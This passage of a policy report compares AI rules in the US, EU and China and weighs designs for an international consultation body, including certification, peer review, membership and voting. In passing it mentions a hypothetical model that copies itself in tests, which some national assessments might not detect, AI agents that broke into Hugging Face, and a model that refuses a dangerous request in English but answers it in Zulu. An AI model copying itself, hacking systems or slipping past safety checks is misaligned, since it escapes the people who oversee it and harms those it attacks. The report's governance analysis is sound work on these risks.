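Many governments are reluctant to go beyond shared definitions because they think strict rules would help their rivals. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, attributes America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier over concern that it could weaken the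 country's technological lead. When the administration then began to limit the release of some models, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that this could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country gives up safety rules now to win the race and plans to regulate afterwards. China has a milder version. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI included blanket licensing before release. The final text dropped the licensing but kept security assessments and strict control of content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

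According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down considerably, and being first makes a country safer.

The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly good. On a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment. But these figures stop in early 2025, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind in late 2026. A short lead may still be valuable to a country that keeps renewing it, even if rivals soon copy each advance.

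Both sides of the debate over how much rules slow developers draw mostly on evidence from other industries. Those who fear regulation can point to the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis and raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most. They can also cite a survey of British technology founders, in which 43 per cent were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be costly, but points to the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the agency charge companies fees. A British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40 per cent.

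These successes show that a quick, well-funded regulator is better than a slow one, but an AI company might still move faster with no regulator at all. Europe's weakness in technology is also poor evidence for either side, because Europe has shallow capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws as well as strict digital rules.

Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while it went through a mandatory security assessment. This contradicts the common American claim that Chinese companies race without rules. It also shows that a rule can delay a release by months, which matters a lot if the gap between the two countries is only a few months. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

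On security, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards gives a country a few months' advantage but creates lasting dangers, because rivals and criminals soon obtain the same abilities. This is persuasive for AI that can help people make biological weapons. It is less persuasive for abilities that a government could use in those few months to defend itself, such as by repairing weak encryption before anyone else finds the flaw.

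A joint rule would make much of this dispute unnecessary. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and a new safety test takes two. The lead falls to four months if only American companies must take the test, but stays at six if Chinese companies must take it too. Even if Abiri is wrong about the burden of regulation, Washington would lose nothing relative to Beijing under a joint rule. Washington would have to believe that China was applying the test, though, and a company in a third country might not take it.

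### One model in three markets

Suppose an American company wants to release a new frontier model as a chatbot in the United States, the European Union and China in December 2026. The Chinese release is hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

In the United States, the June order set up what the administration calls a voluntary framework. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* places this period before a release to trusted partners, whereas PBS places it before public release. The order explicitly creates no licence requirement.

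The company still could not treat the review as optional. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised officials for having no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

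Since August 2025, European law has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A customer that builds a hiring tool on one of these models therefore has more time to comply, but the developer's duties for the model itself still apply.

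In China the company would need a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before offering the chatbot to the public. Under official guidance, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many about politically forbidden content. The company must also label the model's output.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Federal access for up to 30 days, formally voluntary; California requires a published safety framework and a report on the model | Notice to the Commission, risk tests, safeguards and documentation | Security assessment and filing; labels on generated content |
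| After an incident | No published federal duty; a report to the state in California | A report to the Commission's AI Office | Stop the harmful output, correct the model and tell the regulator |
| Main concern | Hacking and national security | Severe risks to the public, including loss of control | Political content and public order |

#### Clashes and repetition

The most serious conflict is over who may have access to a model. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside knows whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company might have to disobey either Washington or Brussels. The Commission clearly wants such access. The day before Trump signed the order, it confirmed a deal with Anthropic to access the Mythos model, according to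 the trade publication PPC Land.

Chinese content rules cause another conflict. The company would probably have to build a separate version that upholds "core socialist values", and this version might behave differently in other ways. A European test of the original would then be weak evidence of how the Chinese version behaves.

Other demands merely repeat one another. American and European officials both want to know whether the model can break into computer systems, but the American test is classified, so the company cannot show the result to European officials and has to run a second test. After an incident that affects users everywhere, the company would fill in separate forms for California, the European Union and China, each with its own deadline.

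The American federal and Chinese rules may also share a gap. If the model had copied itself in a test, as Country A's did, European law would require the company to assess that risk and reduce it before release, and California would require the company to publish a summary of its assessment. The published parts of the American federal framework deal with hacking, and the Chinese assessment deals mostly with content, so neither would necessarily detect self-copying.

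Officials could most easily begin with the incident forms. A common form would reveal no more than companies already have to report and would require little or no new legislation. Next, officials could agree on how a company should describe a safety test, including the tools the tester used and the number of attempts, so that a regulator elsewhere can judge the result. American and European regulators could then start accepting each other's hacking tests, if the US government were willing to use an unclassified version. The three governments are unlikely ever to agree on political content, and trying to include it would probably prevent agreement on the rest.

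### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a stronger system, *jurisdictional certification*, which would back minimum standards with trade pressure. An International AI Organization would set standards for civilian AI with the help of national regulators, then certify whole countries rather than companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to write the standards into its own law and show that its regulator could enforce them.

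One possible standard would require three licences. Developers would need the first for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to describe the model to their regulator before building it. Companies that train large models would need the second, which would depend on good security and a record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to anyone without a licence. Regulators would have to raise or lower these thresholds as the technology changed.

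Certified countries would then restrict trade with the rest. They would ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries, including goods that companies there had made with the help of uncertified AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Suppose Country B has no AI regulator. Its software companies could not sell to certified countries, and its car makers might also lose customers there if they had used local AI to design their cars. Both would have a strong reason to ask their government for a regulator.

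Aviation works in a similar way. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground an aeroplane. The American aviation authority separately checks countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short.

International penalties often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. The proposal addresses this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from Country B would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties that found that agreements with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

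The design also protects secrets better than international inspection would. Each country's regulator would examine that country's companies, and the international organisation would examine only the regulators. Small states without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

#### Where certification could fail

The rule that makes enforcement automatic also makes the system fragile. If the United States left, every other member would have to ban American AI or lose its certificate. Most would probably vote to change the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that leaves only a weaker agreement, or none.

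China might also see little reason to join. The most attractive reward would be advanced chips, but under the proposal, certification would be required to buy them and would not guarantee a sale. Washington could accept that China regulated its companies well and still refuse to sell, because it wants to stay ahead.

Border controls are also much better at stopping aeroplanes than software. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are public, trade restrictions work only at certain chokepoints. A member could forbid its companies to sell products built on an uncertified Chinese model, but it could hardly stop people from downloading one. The scheme also does not cover military systems.

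Certification might not need a treaty, since each country could adopt the trade rules in its own law. A consultation body could draft the standards and discuss a country's failings before anyone withdrew that country's certificate, but it could not close a market.

### What bank regulators achieved without binding rules

Bank regulators have coordinated for half a century with no power to punish anyone. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt left banks in other countries unpaid. Its members are now central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union. They agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and each member turns these into domestic rules. Under the committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force.

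Since 2012, members have graded one another's rules. A team of regulators from other countries compares a member's rules with the standard line by line and discusses the differences with local officials. The committee then publishes a report with one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant.

The Financial Stability Board does related work for the financial system as a whole. Its members include finance ministries as well as regulators and central banks. They commit to undergo peer reviews, some of a single country and others of a single subject across all members. The board's charter creates no legal obligations either.

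Compliance has been better than one might expect of voluntary rules. Every member of the Basel Committee adopted the main capital requirements of Basel III, the package that followed the financial crisis. Several corrected faults during their reviews and so avoided a worse grade. China received the top grade in 2013. In 2014 the United States was graded "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU had exempted banks from a capital charge on some derivatives trades with companies. The grade embarrassed European officials, but the EU kept the exemption.

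The record is worse where compliance is expensive. In 2009 the G20 countries promised to reform derivatives trading by the end of 2012, and the Financial Stability Board tracked their progress. By 2019 nearly all the Board's members required traders to report their deals. About three-quarters had comprehensive rules for sending standard contracts through a clearing house, and only about half had such rules for trading them on open platforms.

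The last part of Basel III is the most discouraging case. Members agreed on it in 2017 and were supposed to apply it from January 2023. American regulators published a draft only in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and began reworking it. Britain then delayed its own version to January 2027 because it was unclear what the Americans would do. The European Union postponed its rules on trading risks to the same date so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. These delays are much what the race models predict when one large member hesitates.

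An AI version could copy the reviews. Officials from three countries would read another country's rules, question its regulator and publish a grade, without seeing any model's weights. They could not grade the American framework, however, because the government has not published it. Bank regulators also had two advantages that AI officials mostly lack. They could give orders to banks before they began to coordinate, while many AI safety institutes can only ask companies to cooperate. Investors also punish a bank that looks unsafe, but AI customers rarely know which model is safer.

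### A common classification of risks

A more modest proposal is for governments to agree on how serious different risks are. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends that they align their national risk classifications through multilateral consultation and gradually build a system they all recognise, modelled on the international scale for nuclear events. It also recommends that major economies recognise each other's test results in high-risk fields, with regular reviews to keep the standards up to date.

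National rules need coordinating because the same words mean different things in different countries. In European law a hiring tool is "high-risk", while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon carries a "systemic risk". A Chinese official who reads "high-risk" in a European notice might easily think it refers to something far more alarming than a program that sorts job applications.

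Governments could fix this without changing their laws. Each could list its own categories and the common category each one corresponds to, as universities do when they convert foreign grades. Governments might then find, for example, that none of them had a category for a model that copies itself only in tests.

A consultation body could do this work from its first meeting, but it is valuable mostly as preparation, because a common label does not oblige anyone to act on it. The World Internet Conference says little about who would settle a disagreement over a label, and prefers to place the whole system under the United Nations, where agreement tends to be slow. The classified American threshold is another obstacle, because other governments cannot match a category whose definition they are not allowed to see.

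### Would common rules be weak, or wrong?

If every member has to agree, the common rule may be whatever the most reluctant member will accept. If that rule is only a minimum standard, the other members can still do more. Switzerland requires its largest banks to hold more capital than the Basel standards do, and the American aviation authority does its own checks on foreign governments. But a minimum standard can also lead strict countries to weaken their rules. Companies can tell a strict government that it is going beyond what the world considers safe, and the delays to Basel III show that governments listen to such arguments.

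A smaller group of countries could adopt stricter rules among themselves while every country accepts the minimum. Trager and colleagues consider this compatible with their scheme. The arrangement would work best for countries whose markets are too large for companies to abandon. It would do less about a race if the United States or China stayed outside the stricter group.

Sometimes the weakest member is willing but lacks skill. After an ICAO audit in 2016 found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. A state with good AI laws but no one who can test a model would need similar help.

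Bad common rules may be more dangerous than weak ones. If one country misjudges a risk, the others can see the result and avoid the mistake, but if they all use the same rule, they make the mistake together. The first Basel standards, from 1988, treated lending to the governments of most rich countries as risk-free, and later versions continued to favor government debt. Many European banks held large amounts of Greek debt during the Greek debt crisis in 2010.

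Rules for AI go out of date quickly. The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 two years later, according to figures Abiri cites. A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would soon miss models it was meant to cover. Members could set each threshold to expire unless they renew it, or write rules about what a model can do instead of how a company built it.

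The members of a body without legal power can change a recommendation at their next meeting, while a treaty amendment may need approval from dozens of parliaments. However, a government can drop a good recommendation as easily as a bad one. It would make sense to keep technical thresholds in recommendations and save treaties for duties that are unlikely to go out of date, such as the duty to have a regulator with the power to stop the release of an AI system.

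## Who would belong, and how the body would decide

How quickly the members could change a recommendation depends on how many there are and whether any one of them can block the change. The membership also affects how much a government will disclose, because officials will tell one rival things they would not tell 192 other delegations.

### Two states, a small group or everyone

A body made up only of the United States and China would be the quickest and most private. The two delegations could meet the same evening, and if a secret leaked, there would be only two possible sources. This is also the size most likely to include both powers, since they have already agreed on an alert channel. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) offer some support for a small body in *Global AI governance*, pointing out that few places can develop or regulate advanced AI, so agreement between China, the European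 Union and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, "legitimacy questions aside".

If copies of Country A's model were running in Kenya, Kenyan officials would have to order the shutdown at the request of governments that had never consulted them. States have refused to follow rules they did not help to write. Roberts and colleagues note that some would not ratify conventions of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, for that reason, and pressed for a United Nations process instead. They got one on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted a separate convention in December 2024.

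A body of all UN members would have the most legitimacy. António Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN should lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But 193 delegations would struggle to keep talks confidential, and if each spoke for three minutes, one round would take more than nine and a half hours. Both powers already belong to the UN, but they might not use it for these talks. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology at the time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight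 of AI* (2026).

Between these extremes is a group of perhaps a dozen states that build frontier AI or supply what it needs. Besides the United States and China, it might include Britain, France and Canada, which have strong laboratories; the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines; and South Korea and Japan, which supply memory chips and materials. A dozen delegations can meet within a day. They would leak more than two would, though the tiers of access described earlier would limit the damage.

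The hardest thing to predict is whether both powers would join a group of this size. Middle-sized countries probably would. By President Emmanuel Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government signed the Paris Call within two weeks of its launch. But nearly all the important suppliers are American allies, so China would be heavily outnumbered, and its foreign ministry already objects to closed, exclusive circles. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a member state. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum avoids this dispute by including Taiwan as an economy called "Chinese Taipei".

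The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a useful model for combining expertise with wider representation. Thirteen of its 35 seats go to states that the outgoing board designates as the most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials, and the full membership elects the other 22. An AI council of 15 could reserve nine seats for builders and suppliers and let the rest of the world elect six members by region. States outside the council would still receive alerts and could ask for a consultation.

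A council like this seems the best compromise for a consultation body, provided that both powers join. Without China, the council would still be faster than the UN and more legitimate than a private line, but it would lack one of the two rivals whose competition it was supposed to manage. Private talks between the two rivals would then be more useful than a council of friendly states.

### The case of states without frontier companies

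Most countries have had little say in AI governance so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states and none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI before it.

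Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained in Bridgetown that small states rarely get to comment on rules that affect them. When an interviewer asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. It would let Barbados act before any council had met, but it would work only on models that people use through the developer's computers, not on downloaded copies.

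These countries would also help the members find more faults, because they can test models in more languages and settings. allAfrica reports that the UN's scientific panel found models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A tester in Johannesburg might discover that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Zulu, a language the developer's own staff may never have tried.

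Few of these countries have the computing power to do it. At a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said that Brazil has 1 per cent of the world's data centres, and half of Latin America's, but only 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power. He thought every country needed access to computing power, but not necessarily its own. According to Xinhua, participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Civil society groups from poorer countries went further and called for "a global facility for public compute", Third World Network reports. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, describes this facility as a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers from developing countries.

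In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says it wants its member governments to help set standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. It also asks for rules that work together without being uniform, and for promises backed by money and audits.

A consultation body would be poorly suited to meeting the whole demand for computing power. A facility large enough to support national AI industries would cost billions, dominate the body's agenda, and need chips whose export Washington controls. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the body could reasonably run a shared testing facility for members that have none. This would let those members participate usefully, but a government that wants its own AI industry would still need something like the capacity-building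 fund that Guterres has proposed.

If the body offered poorer countries nothing, many could turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Countries between the United States and China may prefer not to side with either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of these countries can match either power alone, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. Elected seats would give them a place to act together.

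### Consensus or voting

A consultation body has fewer decisions to make than a regulator, because each government still decides what to do about its own models. Any member must be able to put a matter on the agenda alone, as in NATO. If that took a vote, Country A's allies could block discussion of its test result. The secretariat should also pass on alerts without needing approval. The members would then have to agree mainly on joint advice, the budget and new admissions.

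NATO decides by consensus. Its secretary general often circulates a draft that takes effect unless a government objects by a deadline. This is quick when no member feels strongly, but consensus also lets a single member hold out for concessions. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 and was not admitted until March 2024, because Turkey and then Hungary withheld their approval.

Voting solves that problem but can deprive a body of information. In September 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. After the board reported Iran to the Security Council the following February, Iran withdrew the wider access it had voluntarily given inspectors. The agency still had its ordinary inspections, but a consultation body would have none, and a member that lost an important vote could stop sharing much with the others.

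Christoph tries to make voting acceptable to powerful states by weighting it. In the assembly of the proposed International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO), a state with advanced AI gets 100 base votes, a middle-tier state gets 50, and any other state gets 25. Companies and civil society groups share 200. Critical decisions need two-thirds of the total, and no state has a veto.

The weights give the leading powers less influence than they seem to. If all 193 UN members joined, with five in the top tier and 30 in the middle, there would be 6,150 base votes. The United States and China together would hold 200 of these, or about 3 per cent, the same as the companies and civil society groups. The 158 states in the lowest tier would hold 64 per cent. Christoph gives advanced states extra votes for their technological contributions, but these would have to be very large before Washington could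 feel safe. The proposal also forbids any coalition to exercise more than 40 per cent of the votes, which, taken literally, would make a two-thirds majority impossible.

Consensus is the safer rule for joint advice between rivals, with one change. If the members could not agree on a text within a day or two, the secretariat could send out the advice in its supporters' names, along with the objections. A single government could then refuse to sign a warning about Country A's model but could not stop other governments from reading it.

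### The secretariat and its seat

The UN advisory body proposed a light, agile AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to serve as the "glue" between its other proposals. Such an office can organise meetings and keep records. To judge Country A's test, a secretariat would also need people who have run such tests, especially since many member governments have nobody who could explain the results.

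Experienced researchers would be expensive to hire because AI companies pay them far more than international organisations do. The secretariat could borrow specialists from national testing institutes, but they would expect to return to those institutes and might hesitate to embarrass them. Governments would also worry, with some reason, about spies on the staff. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who ran the UN department responsible for Security Council affairs, secretly worked for American intelligence before he defected in 1978. It would be sensible for the staff to pass sensitive files between governments without keeping copies.

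The body's location matters because the host government decides who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him. Chinese delegates could not be certain of admission to New York during a crisis. The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization places its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), but American officials would be unlikely to take an unreleased model's test results there.

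Geneva, Vienna and Singapore are all plausible seats for the body. A neutral seat makes access more reliable but does not keep secrets safe. For decades starting in 1970, American intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss.

The consultation body would not need its own scientific panel, because the UN already has one. The advisory body wanted governments to discuss the panel's reports at their policy dialogue, much as climate negotiators use the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also wanted the panel to issue extra reports when new risks appeared, and the consultation body could request one. The panel could establish from published research whether models above a certain level of ability tend to copy themselves. The secretariat's specialists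 would examine the confidential results from Country A, because independent scientists who publish their conclusions are badly placed to do so.

### The role of companies

Any consultation about a new model depends on what its developer knows. But the developer has a strong interest in the outcome, and if it had a vote, it would be voting on its own product.

Judit Bayer, a law professor whose plan for a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) appeared in Tech Policy Press, would make the large companies members. Bayer compares them to medieval lords, who held land and troops that the king needed. Companies control the infrastructure, they often agree on technical standards when their governments are quarrelling, and they will lobby whether or not they have a seat, so Bayer would rather have them lobby in the open. The International Labour Organization is a precedent for giving employers votes.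 Since 1919, each country has sent two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to its conference, and all four vote independently.

That system works partly because the workers' delegates vote too, and AI has no equally organised group to balance the companies. Roberts and colleagues observe that companies have the least to gain from strict protections. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped found, because it concluded that the partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

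A company that heard Country A describe a competitor's model would also learn how far ahead that competitor was and might speed up, as in the model of safety warnings discussed earlier. It therefore makes sense for a company to explain its own results, answer questions, and leave before the governments talk. Cloud companies and other developers would receive only what they needed to protect their systems. The national laws that require companies to disclose information would also have to require them to attend.

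### Which proposals consult and which regulate

The policy dialogue proposed by the UN advisory body is the purest example of consultation, and also the weakest. Governments would meet twice a year, once mainly on opportunities and once mainly on risks, and could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The General Assembly then created a dialogue that meets only once a year.

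The 2024 Venice statement from IDAIS proposes a better choice of participants: national AI safety authorities, whose staff know what a test result means. They would agree on incident reports and contingency plans and keep these up to date. But the body would also require model registration from the start, and it could later set standards and help enforce them, for example by making market access depend on compliance. It would start close to consultation and gradually become a regulator, which might make a cautious government hesitate to join.

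In a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, *The AI Power Paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. National regulators and standards organisations would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading, and would deal directly with technology companies. National regulators would still do most of the enforcement.

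The Club of Rome published a set of proposals for the UN by the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give early warnings. An international system would certify AGI as secure, and a framework convention would set shared objectives. The UN would also study whether to create an AGI agency. The observatory could be useful to a consultation body, but most of the other proposals are for regulation.

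Bayer's organisation would combine crisis response with safety requirements. Governments could veto its basic standards, and companies would have to sign contracts before offering powerful application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. A company that broke the standards could lose its access keys. The organisation could therefore enforce its standards without inspectors, but this wouldn't affect people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they don't need anyone's API.

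| Proposal | Members | How it decides | Experts | Role of companies | Consults or regulates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI: policy dialogue and AI office | All UN states | Discussion only | Separate scientific panel; small UN office | Contribute to part of each session | Consults |
| IDAIS: body of safety authorities | National AI safety authorities | No voting rule given | The authorities themselves | Registered and audited at home | Consults at first, regulates increasingly |
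| Bremmer and Suleyman: Geotechnology Stability Board | Regulators and standards organisations | No voting rule given | Pooled from the members | Direct partners | Mostly consults; members regulate |
| Millennium Project, in Club of Rome: UN measures on AGI | All UN states | Left to a convention and a feasibility study | AGI observatory | Subject to certification | Mostly regulates |
| Christoph: IAIGO | States, companies and civil society | Weighted votes, no vetoes | Scientific board that approves research | Share 200 votes with civil society | Regulates |
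| Bayer, in Tech Policy Press: GAITO | States, companies, researchers and civil society | States can veto basic standards | Independent working groups | Full members, bound by contract | Both |

Neither the UN dialogue nor the Venice body would require Country A to discuss the January release before deciding on it, while Christoph's organisation would take over the decision. A duty to consult would fit most easily into the Venice body or the Geotechnology Stability Board, because both centre on officials who could use the information.

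### One body among many

Some analysts doubt that any single institution will govern AI. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence in spring 2023, but the search for a single solution had faded within a year. The paper predicts a *regime complex* instead, meaning overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks and networks of cities.

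The argument is partly practical. AI raises several unrelated problems, and a group that can settle rules for military use may be useless for sharing computing power. Separate institutions can have different members, so a dispute in one need not stop work in another, and many can start without a treaty. Roberts and colleagues agree and would rather strengthen existing institutions than add new ones. They point out that the Global Partnership on AI, a new body with a fairly narrow membership, made little progress on meaningful rules after its launch in 2020.

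Both papers acknowledge the drawbacks. Without a coordinator, institutions repeat each other's work and leave gaps. A government that dislikes one forum can move to another or found its own, which the Carnegie Endowment considers especially likely between the United States and China. China's new organisation, for example, operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN already had a forum that included every country. Small foreign ministries suffer most because they cannot send an expert to every meeting.

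A consultation body could therefore make things worse, and it would certainly add to the overlap among existing bodies if it wrote its own technical standards, founded another scientific panel and ran a development fund. The case for it is stronger if it limits itself to the duty to consult, which no existing body has.

The body might also connect existing institutions. Country A's officials can currently send their finding to the network of testing institutes, to an ally or to nobody, and would probably choose the option least likely to draw an objection. A duty to consult would require them to bring it to the body first. The secretariat could then ask the institutes to repeat the test, give the scientific panel a version it could publish, and tell the Security Council if the matter began to threaten peace. It would have no authority over these institutions, but they would all be working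 from the same account of what had happened.

Much of this could grow out of existing arrangements, as Roberts and colleagues would prefer. The staff of the American-Chinese alert channel could become the core of a secretariat, and the testing institutes could lend it specialists. The connection would last only while the main powers used it. If Washington took every serious matter to the private channel and Beijing took its partners' concerns to Shanghai, the other members would learn little beyond what they could have read in the news.

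## Consultation compared with winning the race, deterrence and a binding treaty

Washington and Beijing will use a consultation body only if they think it serves them better than the alternatives. They could try to win the race and set the rules afterwards, threaten to sabotage a rival that is about to win, ban the most dangerous development by treaty, or build AGI in one joint project. Each alternative has serious supporters and could be combined with consultation to some extent.

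### Winning and setting the rules

The American government's strategy is to stay ahead. According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Under the full plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the United States would sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they do not come to depend on China. It would also tighten chip controls, use tariffs if necessary to bring allies into line, and oppose both burdensome rules and Chinese influence in international bodies.

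There is a decent safety argument for seeking a lead. According to the plan, adversaries' models will probably later pose the dangers already seen in American ones, so the leader gets some warning. A country that is well ahead can also stop to test a worrying model without falling behind, while a country level with its rival may feel that it cannot. A lead may also make the rival more willing to talk. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent gave the American lead as the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all.

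On this view, talks are useful only while they require no sacrifice. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). After the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using for hacking, according to AsiaOne.

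Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes Trump as telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Turkish state news agency reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The first version rejects strong rules of any kind, while the second rejects only international ones. Neither rules out a consultation body, which makes no binding rules, although officials who fear a drift towards global governance might not believe that it would remain non-binding.

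The safety argument for winning the race works only if Washington uses some of its few months' lead for caution, and a government that thinks only winning matters is unlikely to do that. A lead over China also gives no protection against an American model that goes wrong, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

Buying American chips is also unlikely to make other countries accept rules. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that the plan describes partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. Countries that dislike this treatment can join China's organisation.

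Washington already holds talks while trying to stay ahead in AI, and Bessent has treated the two as separate. He said that the understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Talks can be kept separate from competition when they cover alerts and testing methods, where neither side gives up much advantage, but not when they cover whether to delay the world's strongest model.

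Even a government set on winning would benefit from better information. According to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*, Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to end up in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. A Chinese regulator could have corrected that last claim at any regular meeting by mentioning China's security assessments.

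### Does talking give cover to the race?

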